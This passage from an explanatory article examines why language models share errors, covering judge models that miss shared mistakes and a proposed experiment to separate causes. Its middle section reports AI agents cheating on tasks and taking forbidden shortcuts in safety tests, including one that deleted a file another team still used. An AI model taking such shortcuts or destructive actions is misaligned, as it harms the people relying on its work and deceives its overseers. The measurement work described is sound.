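| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
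| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even if they came from different companies. This makes it harder to get both accuracy and diversity by buying the best model from each supplier.

Agreement between models also makes them less reliable at grading each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A required safety test that uses a model as judge could likewise miss errors that the judge shares.

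Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are much more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the choice of baseline, models and questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten benchmarks.

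For each pair of models, the other 36 were used to estimate how often two models that both miss a question would pick the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs still averaged about 0.14.

Agreement above this baseline can still have innocent explanations. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so it does not account for the tendency of all models to fail on hard questions, which Eckhardt and Lee described for ordinary programs.

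Tieman and Markou also measured how similarly the models wrote by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. The pairs with the least similar writing averaged 0.086 for shared errors, compared with 0.167 for the most similar. Buyers could use writing similarity to choose models that fail together less often, but it does not show why the models differ.

Forecasting results are weaker evidence of shared flaws than they appear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and suggests shared data, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of each question is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore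 have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no training.

Some inputs that an attacker designs to make one model misbehave also work on others, which is further evidence that models share weaknesses.

#### Sharing a habit without sharing an answer

None of these correlations is good evidence for the scoring argument. A scoring rule can explain why models answer when they are unsure, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT began with "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three guessed, but their answers differed, so anyone who compared them would have noticed the problem.

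Diversity can help even against a flaw that every model has, such as guessing when it doesn't know the answer. Two models that guess a birthday at random will agree only about once in 365 times, so comparing their answers exposes most of the guesses. Comparison doesn't expose a false claim that both models learned from the same websites.

### Cheating rates that differ almost eightyfold

Models from leading developers can misbehave at very different rates, which suggests that similar training does not always produce similar flaws. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example of cheating, an agent that had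 to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Models from the same company also differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little, and the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

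Developers do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders cannot say exactly how similar those methods are. One model almost never cheated in these scenarios, so whatever methods the developers share do not force much cheating there. The tendency to cheat may still be common. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took forbidden shortcuts. Those tests used different tasks, and a model counted as having cheated even if it did so only once in a long series. Together, the two results suggest a permitted flaw, which developers can greatly reduce but may not have eliminated.

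### From a protocol to a mandated training standard

The argument that a mandated training standard would spread its flaws to every model depends on five premises:

1. Every developer follows the standard. This is not true of today's behaviour documents, but a law could make it true.
2. The standard contains a mistake. This is likely, judging by how many flaws experts missed in TLS and Wi-Fi. Right-or-wrong scoring shows that a simple rule can have one too.
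3. Training to the standard gives the model the flaw. A conforming WEP device always used a 24-bit IV, whereas training only makes a behaviour more likely. Moon's models could not reliably learn even a rule that their trainer wanted them to follow. This premise is strongest where developers can measure the score and train directly towards it.
4. A developer cannot avoid the flaw and still comply. This fails if the standard sets a minimum and lets developers do better, but holds if it penalises the safer behaviour.
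5. Models with the same flaw fail on the same inputs. This is true of a shared blind spot in a safety test, but guesses about arbitrary facts usually differ.

Setting a minimum score can force developers to accept a flaw that a standard would otherwise only permit. Suppose a law required 80% accuracy on a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining. A model knows the answers to 75% of the questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would fail with 75% if it abstained when unsure, but pass with 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 82.5% if it guessed. Until the developer can make the model more knowledgeable, the only way to comply is to let it guess.

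The comparison with protocols is therefore most convincing for a compulsory test with a faulty score, and least convincing for a written statement of principles, because each developer would interpret it and train for it differently. In one respect, a shared flaw would also be easier to fix in models than in protocols, because models can communicate without sharing a training method. A developer could therefore adopt a better method alone, unless that led to a legal penalty or a lower leaderboard ranking.

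### An experiment to separate the causes

Models can make the same mistake because the standard is flawed, they share data, one copies another, or the task is hard for all of them. Copying happens when a developer trains one model on another's answers, or builds on another company's model without saying so. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

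To tell these causes apart, researchers could collect two separate sets of training text, neither containing text written by other models, and write two scoring rules, one with a penalty for errors and one without. They would train several models on each of the four combinations of text and rule, then train more models on the first models' answers. They would give every model the same new questions.

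| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Flaw in the scoring rule | Models guess more under the rule without a penalty, whichever text they learned from |
| Shared data | Models that learned from the same text give the same wrong answers under both rules |
| Copying | Models trained on another model's answers repeat its particular mistakes |
| Hard questions | All groups fail on the same questions, whatever their text or rule |

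Several causes could operate at once, in which case the experiment would measure how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer, and the experiment should include both kinds. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, so ignorance alone would not easily explain a difference in how it responds.

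Moon's study comes closest to such an experiment, because the developers of the models it studied had released versions from successive stages of training. On multiple-choice questions, the models' overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preference data than before it. The training method may have caused the increase, but so may the preference data, which came from only two main sources.

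Pretraining several of the largest models for an experiment would cost far too much, so researchers would have to use small ones, and the results might not carry over to the largest. Moon's small models did not respond to the stated threshold, while the four much more capable models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as it rose.
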